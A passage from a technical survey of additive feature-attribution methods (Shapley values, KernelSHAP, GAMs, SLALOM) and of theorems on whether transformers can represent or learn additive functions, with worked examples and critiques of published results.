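where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from d. With ten inputs, a copy with one visible input gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP, the algorithm based on this regression, treats those two cases as hard constraints, so the surrogate must match the network on the fully hidden and the fully visible input.

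The SHAP surrogate can be wrong everywhere else. In the example, it predicts 0 for "good" and −3 for "not", each off by 2. With the four cases weighted equally, its R² is 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the best additive fit, found by least squares. The two surrogates give the words the same effects and differ only in the constant, which SHAP fixes at 0 and least squares sets to 1.

With more inputs, the effects can also differ. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that other weights in the same regression produce other recognisable sets of coefficients. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) finds that LIME's usual exponential weights and the Shapley weights attribute nonlinear effects to inputs quite differently.

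### The correspondence with additive models

Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work out exactly what a Shapley value keeps of a function. They start from a value function v, a rule that gives an output for every set S of visible inputs. With every input visible, v must equal the network's output, and v(S) may depend only on the values of the inputs in S. For any such v, Hoeffding's formula with v(T) in place of E[f | X_T] splits the network into terms f_S that sum exactly to the output. For "not good", the terms are 2 for "good", −1 for "not" and −4 for the pair, which is the formula 2·good − not − 4·good·not from the earlier sections. Bordt and von Luxburg also prove the converse, that every way of splitting the network into such terms comes from exactly one value function. An analyst who chooses how to hide inputs is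 therefore also choosing a decomposition.

The Shapley value of input i is then

Φ_i = f_i + ½ (sum of its pair terms) + ⅓ (sum of its three-way terms) + … + (1/d) f_{1…d}

Every interaction is divided equally among its members. "Good" gets 2 + ½(−4) = 0 and "not" gets −1 + ½(−4) = −3.

Since the formula merges all these terms into one number per input, very different functions can have the same Shapley values. For example, a network that ignores "good" and scores −3 whenever "not" is visible also has Shapley values of 0 and −3. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which every input gets f(x)/d regardless of its own value. The product of 20 fair signs from the previous section behaves this way. When the product is 1, each sign gets 0.05, although flipping any one of them would change the output by 2.

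An additive explanation loses nothing if the network has no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that in a GAM, each input's Shapley value equals its shape function at the current value minus the function's average. This holds no matter how nonlinear the function is, but it depends on how the analyst fills in hidden inputs. With interventional SHAP, which draws them from the data without regard to the visible inputs, the result holds even when inputs are correlated. Observational SHAP draws values consistent with the visible inputs, so the result requires the inputs to be independent.

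For the network from the previous section whose output is just x₂, observational SHAP gives x₁ a value of ρx₁/2, even though the network ignores x₁. This value is half of the spurious main effect in Hoeffding's formula.

Bordt and von Luxburg checked the interventional result in practice by training a GAM and running the standard KernelSHAP software on it. The KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the GAM's own curve. Enouen and Liu call SHAP and GAMs dual to each other, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses this link to explain Shapley values with additive models.

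### Keeping some of the interactions

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the correspondence with n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every set of up to n inputs. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they are the full list of terms f_S. In the example, going from n = 1 to n = 2 gives the pair its own value of −4 and removes the half of it that had been included in each word's value. "Good" goes from 0 to 2 and "not" from −3 to −1, so the interaction is visible and all four scores can be recovered.

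In general, n-Shapley values recover a GAM of order n exactly, under the same conditions on hidden inputs as before. Two other extensions of the Shapley value, the Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, also do this.

When the network contains interactions of a higher order than n, they are spread across the lower-order scores, sometimes confusingly. For example, a function that is 1 if three words are all visible and 0 otherwise has only a three-way term. Ordinary Shapley values give each word 1/3. With n = 2, the recursive definition gives each pair 1/2 and each word −1/6, so all three words get negative scores even though making a word visible never lowers the function's value.

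High-order terms are also hard to estimate from data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken prohibitively many samples, and small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

### Sharing an output and predicting one

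There is a good defence of giving "good" a zero. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) presents the Shapley value as a way to divide a payout, and Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the payout.
- **Dummy:** a player who never changes the result gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** players with identical effects get identical shares.
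- **Linearity:** the shares for the sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

Economists use the rule similarly, to divide overall income inequality among factors such as education and gender, as *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes. On this view, the −4 belongs to "good" and "not" jointly, and splitting it equally is a fair convention rather than a prediction of what happens when a word is removed.

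*Beyond Additivity* (2025) objects that Shapley's framework implicitly assumes an additive structure, which researchers rarely check. This objection seems too strong when Shapley values are used only to divide a network's output among its features. The axioms restrict the rule for dividing the output, and that rule works for any network, additive or not. Additivity starts to matter when someone uses the shares to predict outputs.

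People do use the scores that way. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) describes them as a simple "predictive model" that mimics the original one near the input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. The dummy axiom doesn't support that inference. It guarantees a score of zero for any input with no effect, but an input can also score zero when it does have an effect, as "good" does.

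The gap between an additive explanation and the network can be large. Suppose a network outputs 1 if all 20 words of a text are visible and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.05. If you hide one word, the values of the others add up to 0.95, but the network outputs 0. Averaged over all ways of hiding words, the error is about 0.5.

The defence answers the complaint that the numbers are wrong, but it doesn't much help a loan applicant who wants to know what a higher income would have done. Changing the income and running the network again would be better. If prediction is the goal, the Shapley weights also have no strong justification. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) gives sets of different sizes different weights and reports a lower error in recovering a model's predictions, even when the model is linear.

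### A map of the methods

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) shows that much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from two choices. One is how to fill in hidden inputs. A method can use a fixed baseline such as a placeholder, sample from the hidden inputs' marginal distribution, as interventional SHAP does, or sample from their distribution conditional on the visible inputs, as observational SHAP does.

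The other choice is how much of each interaction to credit to an input. A pure effect is the change from showing the input when all other inputs are hidden, so it contains no interactions. A full effect is the same change when all other inputs are visible, so it contains every interaction that involves the input. The Shapley value, which Fumagalli and colleagues call a partial effect, divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved.

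| Effect in "not good" | Share of the −4 | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | none | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Partial (Shapley) | half | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Full | all | −2 | −5 | −7 |

The network, the text and the way of hiding words are the same in all three rows, yet "good" is positive in the first, neutral in the second and negative in the third. Occlusion, a common technique that hides one input at a time, computes full effects. LIME doesn't quite fit the scheme because of its distance weights, and its −0.67 for "good" lies between the partial and full effects.

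If the network is additive, the three effects are equal for any fixed baseline. So if an input's pure and full effects differ, the input must interact with at least one other input. Computing both effects takes at most four runs of the network. Equal effects don't prove that the input has no interactions, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

Fumagalli and colleagues found such a difference in a language model trained to rate film reviews. In "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. "But" had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", as expected of a word that reverses what came before it.

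The treatment of hidden inputs can matter as much. Fumagalli and colleagues ran a test with four inputs, one of which had no influence on the outcome, and raised the correlation between inputs to 0.9. With conditional filling, the irrelevant input then had as large a pure effect as the other three, because its value was nearly as informative as theirs. With a fixed baseline, the correlation made no difference.

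### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the best-known negative result about these methods. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline distribution μ:

Σ over j of Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

A method is linear if, whenever f is a sum of one-input functions, input j gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the network's gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

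Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one input moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user sees only the attributions and may apply any decision rule to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models with one behaviour, such as rising, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability across all models with the other behaviour. Tossing a coin achieves equality in the bound, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

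The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary over an interval wider than the window of size δ, and the baseline distribution must put some probability on the part of that interval outside the window. Second, the class of models must contain every function that has the chosen behaviour inside the window, whatever the other inputs are, and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

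A network that uses only income shows how the proof works. Completeness and linearity imply that income's attribution equals the network's output at the applicant's income minus its average output over the baseline. Suppose two networks both output 0.5 for this applicant, but near the applicant's income, one network's output rises with income and the other's falls. We can make both averages 0.3 by changing each network's outputs only at incomes far from the applicant's. Both attributions are then 0.2, so nobody can tell from them whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output.

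Both networks in this example are GAMs with a single curve, so the theorem is not about interactions, although people often cite it as a general argument against additive explanations. The theorem is also compatible with Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery result, because the Shapley value gives the height of the curve at one point and the user asked about its slope.

The theorem's first condition fails when each input is either visible or hidden, as in the "not good" example. Such inputs have no slope, and in an additive network a word's attribution equals the effect of hiding it, so only interactions can mislead the reader.

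The guarantee is also a worst case over a very large class of models, so ordinary networks could be much easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that they often aren't. One is a calculation for the functions axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the baseline average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution's sign differs from the slope's at least a quarter of the time.

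That condition isn't quite sufficient. With n = 2 and every baseline value at 0.9, the attribution is 0.19a − 0.1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ in only about 1 per cent of draws. The claim holds if the baseline values average zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues used networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets to test whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked well on images.

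For the question about raising an input, however, Bilodeau and colleagues only checked whether the attribution exceeded a threshold, a method they took from published applications. In a linear model with slope w, the SHAP value is w times the difference between the input and its average (the input minus the average). When w is positive, an input below its average gets a negative attribution, even though raising it would raise the output. Some of the failure may therefore come from this way of reading the attributions.

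*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by testing whether an explanation reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. SHAP fails that test when the reader knows beforehand only that the model is a decision tree.

### Lower bounds on the error

Interactions are the whole problem in a set of bounds by Weiqiu You, Helen Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They measure how badly one number per input must do when it has to predict every masked version of a text. The insertion error for a set S of visible inputs is

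|f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ over i in S of a_i|

where f(0) is the score with everything hidden and a_i is the number for input i. For "not good", the total over all sets is |2 − a| + |−1 − b| + |−3 − a − b|, with a for "good" and b for "not". By the triangle inequality this is at least 4, the size of the four-point test's result. The Shapley values achieve 4, so no other pair of numbers has a lower total.

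The deletion error starts from the full text and compares the drop in score when words are hidden with the sum of those words' numbers. You et al. apply it to the function that is 1 only if all d words are visible. Their theorem expresses the smallest possible total error as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem, and any admissible solution of a companion problem gives a lower bound on that error. One admissible solution gives a bound of zero, so the theorem alone doesn't show how large the error is. They computed it with a solver for up to 20 inputs and conjectured from the results that the total grows exponentially.

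For this function, the conjecture is easy to confirm. By symmetry we can give every word the same number, and for even d the best choice is 2/d, which makes the total error C(d,d/2) − 1. With 20 words the total is 184,755, but there are over a million ways to choose which words to mask, so the average error is only 0.18. With four words the average is 0.31, and it falls roughly as 0.8/√d. The total grows mainly because there are more masked texts.

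The starting point matters even more. If we measure insertion error on the same function and give every word a score of zero, the total error is 1, because the prediction is wrong only for the full text. For a sum of two overlapping products, You and colleagues again find a total that grows with d. But with 18 inputs, giving every input a score of zero produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 masked versions. The average error is tiny because the function is nearly always zero, yet the zero scores explain none of the prediction for the full input.

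You et al. conclude that networks built from one contribution per feature can't model even simple polynomials. This is right for GAMs, since no sum of one-input functions equals a product of two inputs. But the paper's definition is broader and lets the weight on each feature depend on the whole input, so a network can put its entire prediction into one weight and output anything. The bounds limit how well the contributions computed for the full text carry over to its masked versions. You et al. also attribute the errors to correlated features, but the calculation involves no data distribution, and the errors come from the products.

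They address this by assigning contributions to groups of inputs. They prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to bring both kinds of error to zero. For "not good", the groups are "good", "not" and the pair, with contributions of 2, −1 and −4. The 20-word function needs only one group, containing all the words. A description can therefore be short even when its order is as high as possible, but a general function of 20 words may need more than a million groups.

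## Theorems on transformers and additive functions

The limits of additive explanations described in the previous section apply to any network. Transformers have a further problem because attention computes averages, while an additive model needs sums. The impossibility proof by Leemann and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, is based on this mismatch. The proof is sound, but real language models don't meet all of its conditions.

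### The repeated-token proof

The additive model in the proof gives each token a weight that may depend on its position. A text of n tokens gets the log odds

F(t) = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + w_n(t_n)

The transformer is a classifier without positional embeddings, the vectors that real transformers add to their tokens to mark word order. It computes its prediction from the vector at one position, r. In an encoder, such as Google's BERT from 2018, every token attends to the whole text and r is usually the first position. In a decoder, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and r is the last position. With one layer, the output depends only on the starting vector of the token at r and the attention output at r.

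Now give this transformer a text that consists of k copies of one token, such as "perfect".

1. All k tokens have the same starting vector, so they also have the same query, key and value.
2. Every attention score is therefore the same number s, and the softmax gives each token the weight exp(s)/(k × exp(s)) = 1/k.
3. The attention output is k × (1/k) × v = v, the value vector of "perfect", however large k is.
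4. The starting vector at r doesn't depend on k either, so the transformer's output is the same for every k.
5. The additive model's output changes by w_k("perfect") when the text grows from k − 1 copies to k. If that weight isn't zero, the two models must disagree on at least one of the two texts.

Extra heads don't help, because each of them averages identical vectors too. Proposition 4.1 applies to any vocabulary V, any maximum length C of at least 2, any constant b, and any weights w_i such that some token τ has w_i(τ) ≠ 0 at some position i from 2 to C. Under these conditions, no parameters of a single-layer encoder or decoder make F(t) equal to b + Σ w_i(t_i) for every text t of up to C tokens.

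Under the same conditions, a stack of several layers has no such parameters either (Corollary 4.3). After the first layer, every position again holds the same vector, and that vector is the same for every k, so each later layer starts from the same situation as the first. In a decoder, position i spreads its attention over i tokens instead of k, but the average of identical vectors is still the same. The theorem covers all additive functions except constants and functions of the first token alone.

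### Texts of a single length

Both results require the transformer to match the additive model at every length up to C. For a single length n, a short derivation shows that the obstacle disappears. Set all queries to zero, so that every attention score is zero and every weight is 1/n. Let each token's value vector hold its weight w(t). The head then outputs the average weight, and the final layer can multiply it by n and add b:

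b + n × (1/n) × (w(t₁) + … + w(t_n)) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(t_n)

For texts of n tokens, even a one-layer transformer without positional embeddings can represent any additive function whose token weights don't depend on position. On a text of m tokens, the same network multiplies the sum of the token weights by n/m, which is wrong unless m equals n.

The theorem doesn't apply to masking experiments in which a placeholder keeps every masked version at the same length. It may not apply when the experimenter deletes words either, because the proof only uses texts made of one repeated token. For example, deleting words from "not good" can leave three non-empty texts, "good", "not" and "not good" itself. If the value vectors are (1, 0) for "good" and (0, 1) for "not", uniform attention outputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) for these texts. A feed-forward (MLP) layer can turn these three vectors into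 2, −1 and 1, which are exactly additive scores. Additivity fails only on texts such as "good good", which gets 2 instead of 4.

### Start tokens and positional embeddings

BERT's input always begins with a special start token. Leemann and colleagues treat it as an ordinary token in their analysis, but a start token followed by k copies of "perfect" is not a text of identical tokens. Under uniform attention the start token gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), from which later steps can compute k. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a model that uses an extra token in this way to count, and *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) presents a similar counter built by hand. Counting a token is the simplest additive function, with a weight of 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

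With a start token, attention can approximate a sum by itself. Suppose the start token has a value of zero and an attention score whose exponential is M, while every other token has a score of zero. Each of the n other tokens then gets a weight of 1/(M + n). Multiplying the head's output by M gives M/(M + n) times the sum of their values, which is 99 per cent of the sum when M = 10,000 and n = 100.

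Leemann and colleagues accept that positional embeddings would in theory let a transformer distinguish texts of different lengths. They argue that this makes no difference in practice, because the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for every possible text. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, there are astronomically many possible texts. The number of input-output pairs that a two-layer network can represent grows only slightly faster than its number of weights, and each such layer in BERT has a few million weights.

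This argument isn't convincing. The limit applies to networks that must match each input to an arbitrary output, as if by memorising a list. A sum has a simple rule, which is to multiply the average weight m by the length n. If one entry of the positional embedding holds the position number, a decoder's last token carries n, and an encoder can work it out from the average position. One hidden layer can then do the multiplication exactly:

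n × m = Σ over ℓ from 1 to C of [ReLU(m + W(2(n − ℓ) + 1)) − ReLU(W(2(n − ℓ) + 1))]

Here W is the largest absolute weight of any token, and ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each bracket equals m when ℓ is at most n and 0 when ℓ is larger, so exactly n brackets contribute m. The layer needs 2C hidden units, or 2,048 for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, which is fewer than the 3,072 in each of BERT's feed-forward layers.

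Positional embeddings therefore remove the impossibility, at least in a transformer without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. Leemann and colleagues also omit this step from their formal model.

### What training finds

A network that can represent a sum may still fail to learn it, and the evidence on learning supports Leemann and colleagues. They trained ordinary transformers with positional embeddings on additive data, and the transformers did not learn the sum. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023), a standard encoder also failed to learn a general way of counting the cells of each colour in a grid. A variant whose attention weights did not have to sum to 1 succeeded by giving every matching cell a weight of about 0.23.

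In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about very long texts that allows for some positional information. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once. If positional information fades with distance, the final vectors for the two texts become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer. An additive model's outputs for the two texts would have to differ by the same amount at every length. A fixed transformer of this kind therefore can't track a sum indefinitely, although it may do so up to some length. In their tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 often answered 100 when they asked it to add up or count a long row of ones, which suggests that it was estimating.

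The theorem rules out only an exact match, so it doesn't support Leemann and colleagues' conclusion that additive explanations of transformers can't have high fidelity. Suppose a network outputs the average value of 100 tokens, and an additive explanation assigns each token the effect of deleting it alone. If you delete k tokens together, the explanation predicts (100 − k)/99 of the true change. For ten tokens the prediction is 9 per cent too small, which may be acceptable, but for 50 it is only about half the true change.

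### SLALOM, an additive model with a softmax

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that takes averages, as attention does. SLALOM, short for softmax-linked additive log odds model, gives each token two numbers: a value v and an importance s. The log odds for a text are

F(t) = Σ over i of α_i × v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ over j of exp(s(t_j))

When a text has only one token, the output is that token's value. In a longer text, a token's importance determines the weight of its value in the average. Adding the same constant to every importance leaves the weights unchanged, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importances over the vocabulary at a chosen number, such as 0 or 1.

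For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, A with v = 2 and s = 0, and B with v = −1 and s = 1. In the text AB, A has weight 1/(1 + 2.72) = 0.27 and B has weight 0.73, so the output is 2 × 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.19.

| Text | SLALOM's output | Sum of the single-token outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| AA | 2 | 4 |
| AB | −0.19 | 1 |
| AAB | 0.27 | 3 |

Adding a second A to the input A doesn't change the output, but adding one to AB raises the output by 0.46 because some of the weight shifts from B to A.

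Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM if its vectors have at least three entries. They also prove that if a model is a SLALOM and not constant, 2|V| − 1 queries are enough to recover all its parameters, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Querying each token alone gives the |V| values. Pairs of tokens then give the importances. In the example, A's weight in AB is

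(F(AB) − F(B)) / (F(A) − F(B)) = (−0.193 + 1) / 3 = 0.269

and s(B) − s(A) = log(1/0.269 − 1) = 1. (The published proof has this difference with the wrong sign, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) If two tokens have the same value, their mixture shows nothing about their weights, so each token needs a partner with a different value. One such pair for every token except a reference token makes |V| − 1 further queries, and the normalisation fixes the remaining constant.

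Leemann and colleagues note that this minimal procedure is numerically unstable, so in practice they fit SLALOM to thousands of outputs. The recovery theorem also covers only models that are SLALOMs. For any other network, values and importances computed from texts of one or two tokens may poorly predict its outputs on longer texts.

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest value in the text or lower than the lowest. SLALOM therefore can't represent the "not good" model from the earlier sections, in which the words together score lower than either word alone. It also can't score two favourable words together higher than the better of the two. SLALOM captures how tokens compete for attention, but not negation or reinforcement. In Leemann and colleagues' tests, it still predicted the effect of deleting words from reviews more accurately than additive explanations did.

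Like the 20-word function in the previous section, a SLALOM has a short description, but its functional ANOVA generally has interactions of every order because every token's weight depends on all the other tokens.

Leemann and colleagues convert SLALOM back to one number per token with the formula v × exp(s), which they derive from the gradient of the output as a token fades out. The correct gradient is α_i × (v(t_i) − F(t)), but the last step of their derivation drops F(t). For AB, the gradient gives A and B effects of equal size, 0.59 and −0.59, while their formula gives 2 and −2.72 and so ranks B as more influential.

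### Pairs and triples

Attention compares one query with one key at a time, so we might expect transformers to handle pairwise interactions more easily than larger ones. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) test this idea with two tasks on a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the output at position i is 1 if the list contains an x_j that makes x_i + x_j divisible by a fixed number M. In Match3, it is 1 if the list contains two numbers whose sum with x_i is divisible by M. For example, if M = 10 and x_i = 3, the output is 1 in Match2 if the list contains 7, and in Match3 if it contains 2 and 5.

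A single attention head with three numbers in each query and key can solve Match2, even for long lists. The construction places the numbers in the list around a circle, so that the attention score is proportional to cos(2π(x_i + x_j)/M), which is largest exactly when x_i + x_j is divisible by M.

For Match3, Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer with H heads, m numbers per query and p bits per number can succeed only if

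m × p × H > c × N / log log N

for some constant c. The layer must therefore grow almost in proportion to the length of the list, even if the MLPs before and after it have unlimited power. The proof imagines that two people each know part of the list. A layer that solved Match3 would let them find out whether two sets overlap by exchanging roughly m × p × H bits, and that problem is known to need about N bits. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves a similar bound for one layer.

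Neither bound covers deeper transformers. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that these also need to grow with some power of N, but they have only a heuristic argument. Two layers are enough to solve the restricted version of Match3 used in their proof. *InfoFlow* (2026) predicted that a transformer of any fixed size and depth must fail on comparisons of more than two tokens as texts get longer. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) trained models on Match3 and found that, as data and depth increased, standard attention fell behind two designs that process triples directly.

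Triples become easy to detect when the text contains hints about where they are. For example, if the two partners of x_i are always next to each other, two layers are enough. The first adds neighbouring numbers and the second solves Match2 on the sums. Sanford and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that language works like this, as when a model links a subject, verb and object that stand close together, and that most practical tasks break down into pairs.

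"Pairwise" here describes the computation's steps, not the order of the resulting function. The two-layer solution above uses only pairwise steps but produces a three-way interaction. Even Match2 isn't a function of order two, because once one match has set the output to 1, a second match changes nothing.

The size of this effect depends on how often several matches occur together. For 100 independent random numbers, the best model of order two has an R² above 0.99 when M is 10,000, because double matches are very rare. When M is 100, they are common and the R² is only about 0.59.

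### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

The matching results concern what a transformer can represent. Another line of work asks which functions training is likely to find. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, study functions of n inputs that are each 1 or −1, such as visible and hidden words. They measure how strongly the output depends on single inputs by the average sensitivity:

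as(f) = average over all x of ¼ × Σ over i of (f(x) − f(x with input i flipped))²

If the output is also 1 or −1, this is the average number of inputs whose flip would change it. Average sensitivity equals the sum, over all the Fourier terms from the section on the functional ANOVA, of each term's squared coefficient times its order. Dividing it by the variance of f therefore gives the average order of the terms, weighted by each term's variance.

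| Function | Output | Average sensitivity | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | product of all n inputs | n | n |
| MAJORITY | the more common of 1 and −1 | grows as √n | grows as √n |
| FIRST | the first input | 1 | 1 |
| MEAN | average of the inputs | 1/n | 1 |

Transformers can represent PARITY, but researchers have repeatedly found it very hard to train them to compute it, especially on inputs longer than those in training. This is partly because when a head spreads its attention over n tokens, flipping one of them changes the average by only about 1/n, yet every flip must reverse PARITY's output. Layer normalisation can amplify this small difference, but it then also amplifies small errors in the parameters.

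Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, which is the average squared change in the output when you move all the parameters a small distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of more than 12L entries and outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that as n grows and ρ then shrinks to zero,

sharpness ≥ as(f)/(2n) − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider)

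For PARITY, as(f)/(2n) is always one half, so any disturbance to the parameters, however small, changes the outputs substantially once the inputs are long enough. The parameter settings that compute PARITY are isolated points, which gradient-based training is unlikely to find and can easily leave.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with this. On inputs of 4 to 30 tokens, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY and was orders of magnitude lower for the other three functions. They also trained transformers on part of the input-output table of random functions of ten inputs, then used each trained network to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and the difference was largest with the fewest training examples.

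The theorem has limits, several of which Hahn and Rofin point out. It describes very long inputs, covers only encoders, and concerns the shape of the training loss rather than the course of training. It also places no meaningful constraint on learning unless the sensitivity grows in proportion to n. A product of three inputs out of a thousand has a sensitivity of 3, so the theorem doesn't imply that it is hard to learn, and transformers do learn such sparse products well. A bias against interactions among a large share of the tokens is much weaker than a preference for main effects and pairs.

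Low sensitivity and low order also don't always occur together. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low sensitivity. On long enough inputs, practically all of them have at least one input on which no single bit flip changes the output. FIRST is additive but has no such input, so the theory predicts that transformers can't effectively learn it. In practice, they learn it at ordinary lengths.

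### When low order makes a truncated sum accurate

If a network's average order is close to 1, a truncated sum must be accurate. Call the average order a, and let q be the share of the variance in terms of order above k. Those terms have an order of at least k + 1 and all the others have an order of at least 1, so a is at least (1 − q) + (k + 1)q = 1 + kq. The best model of order k therefore has

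R² = 1 − q ≥ 1 − (a − 1)/k

For the additive model, k is 1 and the bound is 2 − a. The "not good" model has an average sensitivity of 4.25 and a variance of 3.25, so a is 1.31 and the bound is 0.69. The bound equals the additive R² from the earlier sections because the "not good" model has no terms above order two.

The bound weakens quickly as the average order a rises. With an average order of 3, it guarantees nothing for a model with only main effects and pairs, and an R² of only 0.8 for a model of order ten. We would need evidence that a trained transformer has an average order near 1 or 2. The theorem about sharpness can't provide it, since on a text of 1,000 tokens it barely distinguishes an average order of 2 from one of 10. Researchers can estimate the average order directly by hiding each word with probability one half and measuring the effect of flipping single words, but the result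 then applies only to that masking scheme.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measures how much the output changes when noise disturbs all the inputs at once. If each disturbed input keeps a correlation of ρ with the original, a term of degree k keeps a fraction ρᵏ of its contribution, so if the output changes little, high-degree terms carry little weight. For texts of 256 tokens, Haris and colleagues calculate that terms of degree 15 and above carry at most 2 per cent of the weight in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma.

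That is encouraging, but it does not rule out substantial interactions of order 3 to 14. The total weight also includes the constant term, which a surrogate matches trivially. For GPT-2, their separate bound from average sensitivity is so low that, if they used the usual formula, the constant must make up most of the total. The high-degree share of the variance could then be considerably larger than the published figure.

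Haris and colleagues also find that a few tokens have most of the influence. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, between five and ten of the 256 tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total. A truncated sum over just those tokens could be much shorter, since ten tokens form 45 pairs and 256 form 32,640. Dropping the other tokens would add some error, because they still had some influence.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that when the inputs are noisy, the bias towards low sensitivity can lead transformers to learn a simpler function than the true one. An additive surrogate might then describe the network accurately while both omit an interaction in the true function.

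A transformer that writes down intermediate results can compute a high-order function even if each pass through the network is low-order. For example, it can compute PARITY one input at a time by multiplying the running product by the next input. Each step is a single pairwise interaction, and Hahn and Rofin find that training on these steps avoids the sharpness problem even at lengths of around 300. The final answer is still a product of all the inputs, so an additive surrogate that predicts it from the original text has an R² of zero.

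## Experiments in which the true function is known

The theorems on transformers don't establish what a trained network has learned from a given dataset. To study that, researchers generate the training data from a function they choose, which they call a planted function.

Planting a function makes it possible to trace errors to their source. Let F be the planted function, f the trained network, g* the most accurate surrogate of a given kind, and g the surrogate that the software actually finds. Then

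g − F = (g − g*) + (g* − f) + (f − F)

The first difference is the fitting procedure's error, the second is the limitation of that kind of surrogate, and the third is the network's own error. With ordinary data F is unknown, so only g − f can be measured, and it combines the first two errors. If F is additive, some additive surrogate equals it exactly, so if an additive surrogate fits the network badly, either the network hasn't learned F or the fitting went wrong.

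### Ten words with known weights

Leemann and colleagues planted a linear rule with a vocabulary of ten words.

| Words | Weight | Chance of each word |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "we", "movie", "watch" | 0 | 1/6 |
| "good", "ok" | 0.6, −0.6 | 1/15 |
| "best", "bad" | 1, −1 | 1/20 |
| "perfect", "worst" | 1.5, −1.5 | 1/20 |

The number of words in each text is the number of heads in 30 fair coin flips, so it averages 15. The words are drawn independently, and their weights add up to the log odds of a positive label. For example, "the good best" has log odds of 1.6, so it gets a positive label with probability 0.83. The networks are trained on the texts and their yes-or-no labels, without the log odds.

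Leemann and colleagues trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and GPT-2 for five rounds of 5,000 texts each, along with two-layer ReLU networks of several widths. They tested all of these models on texts made only of the word "perfect", where each extra copy should raise the log odds by 1.5. The ReLU networks roughly matched this increase. The transformers' output barely changed with the number of copies, and adding layers made no difference. The impossibility proof implies a constant output for transformers without positional embeddings. These models had positional embeddings, and BERT also had its start token, but they did not learn to use either to count the words.

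The scores of a four-layer BERT show the problem in more detail:

| Text | Planted log odds | BERT's log odds |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "perfect perfect" | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "worst" | −1.5 | −2.6 |
| "worst worst" | −3.0 | −2.5 |
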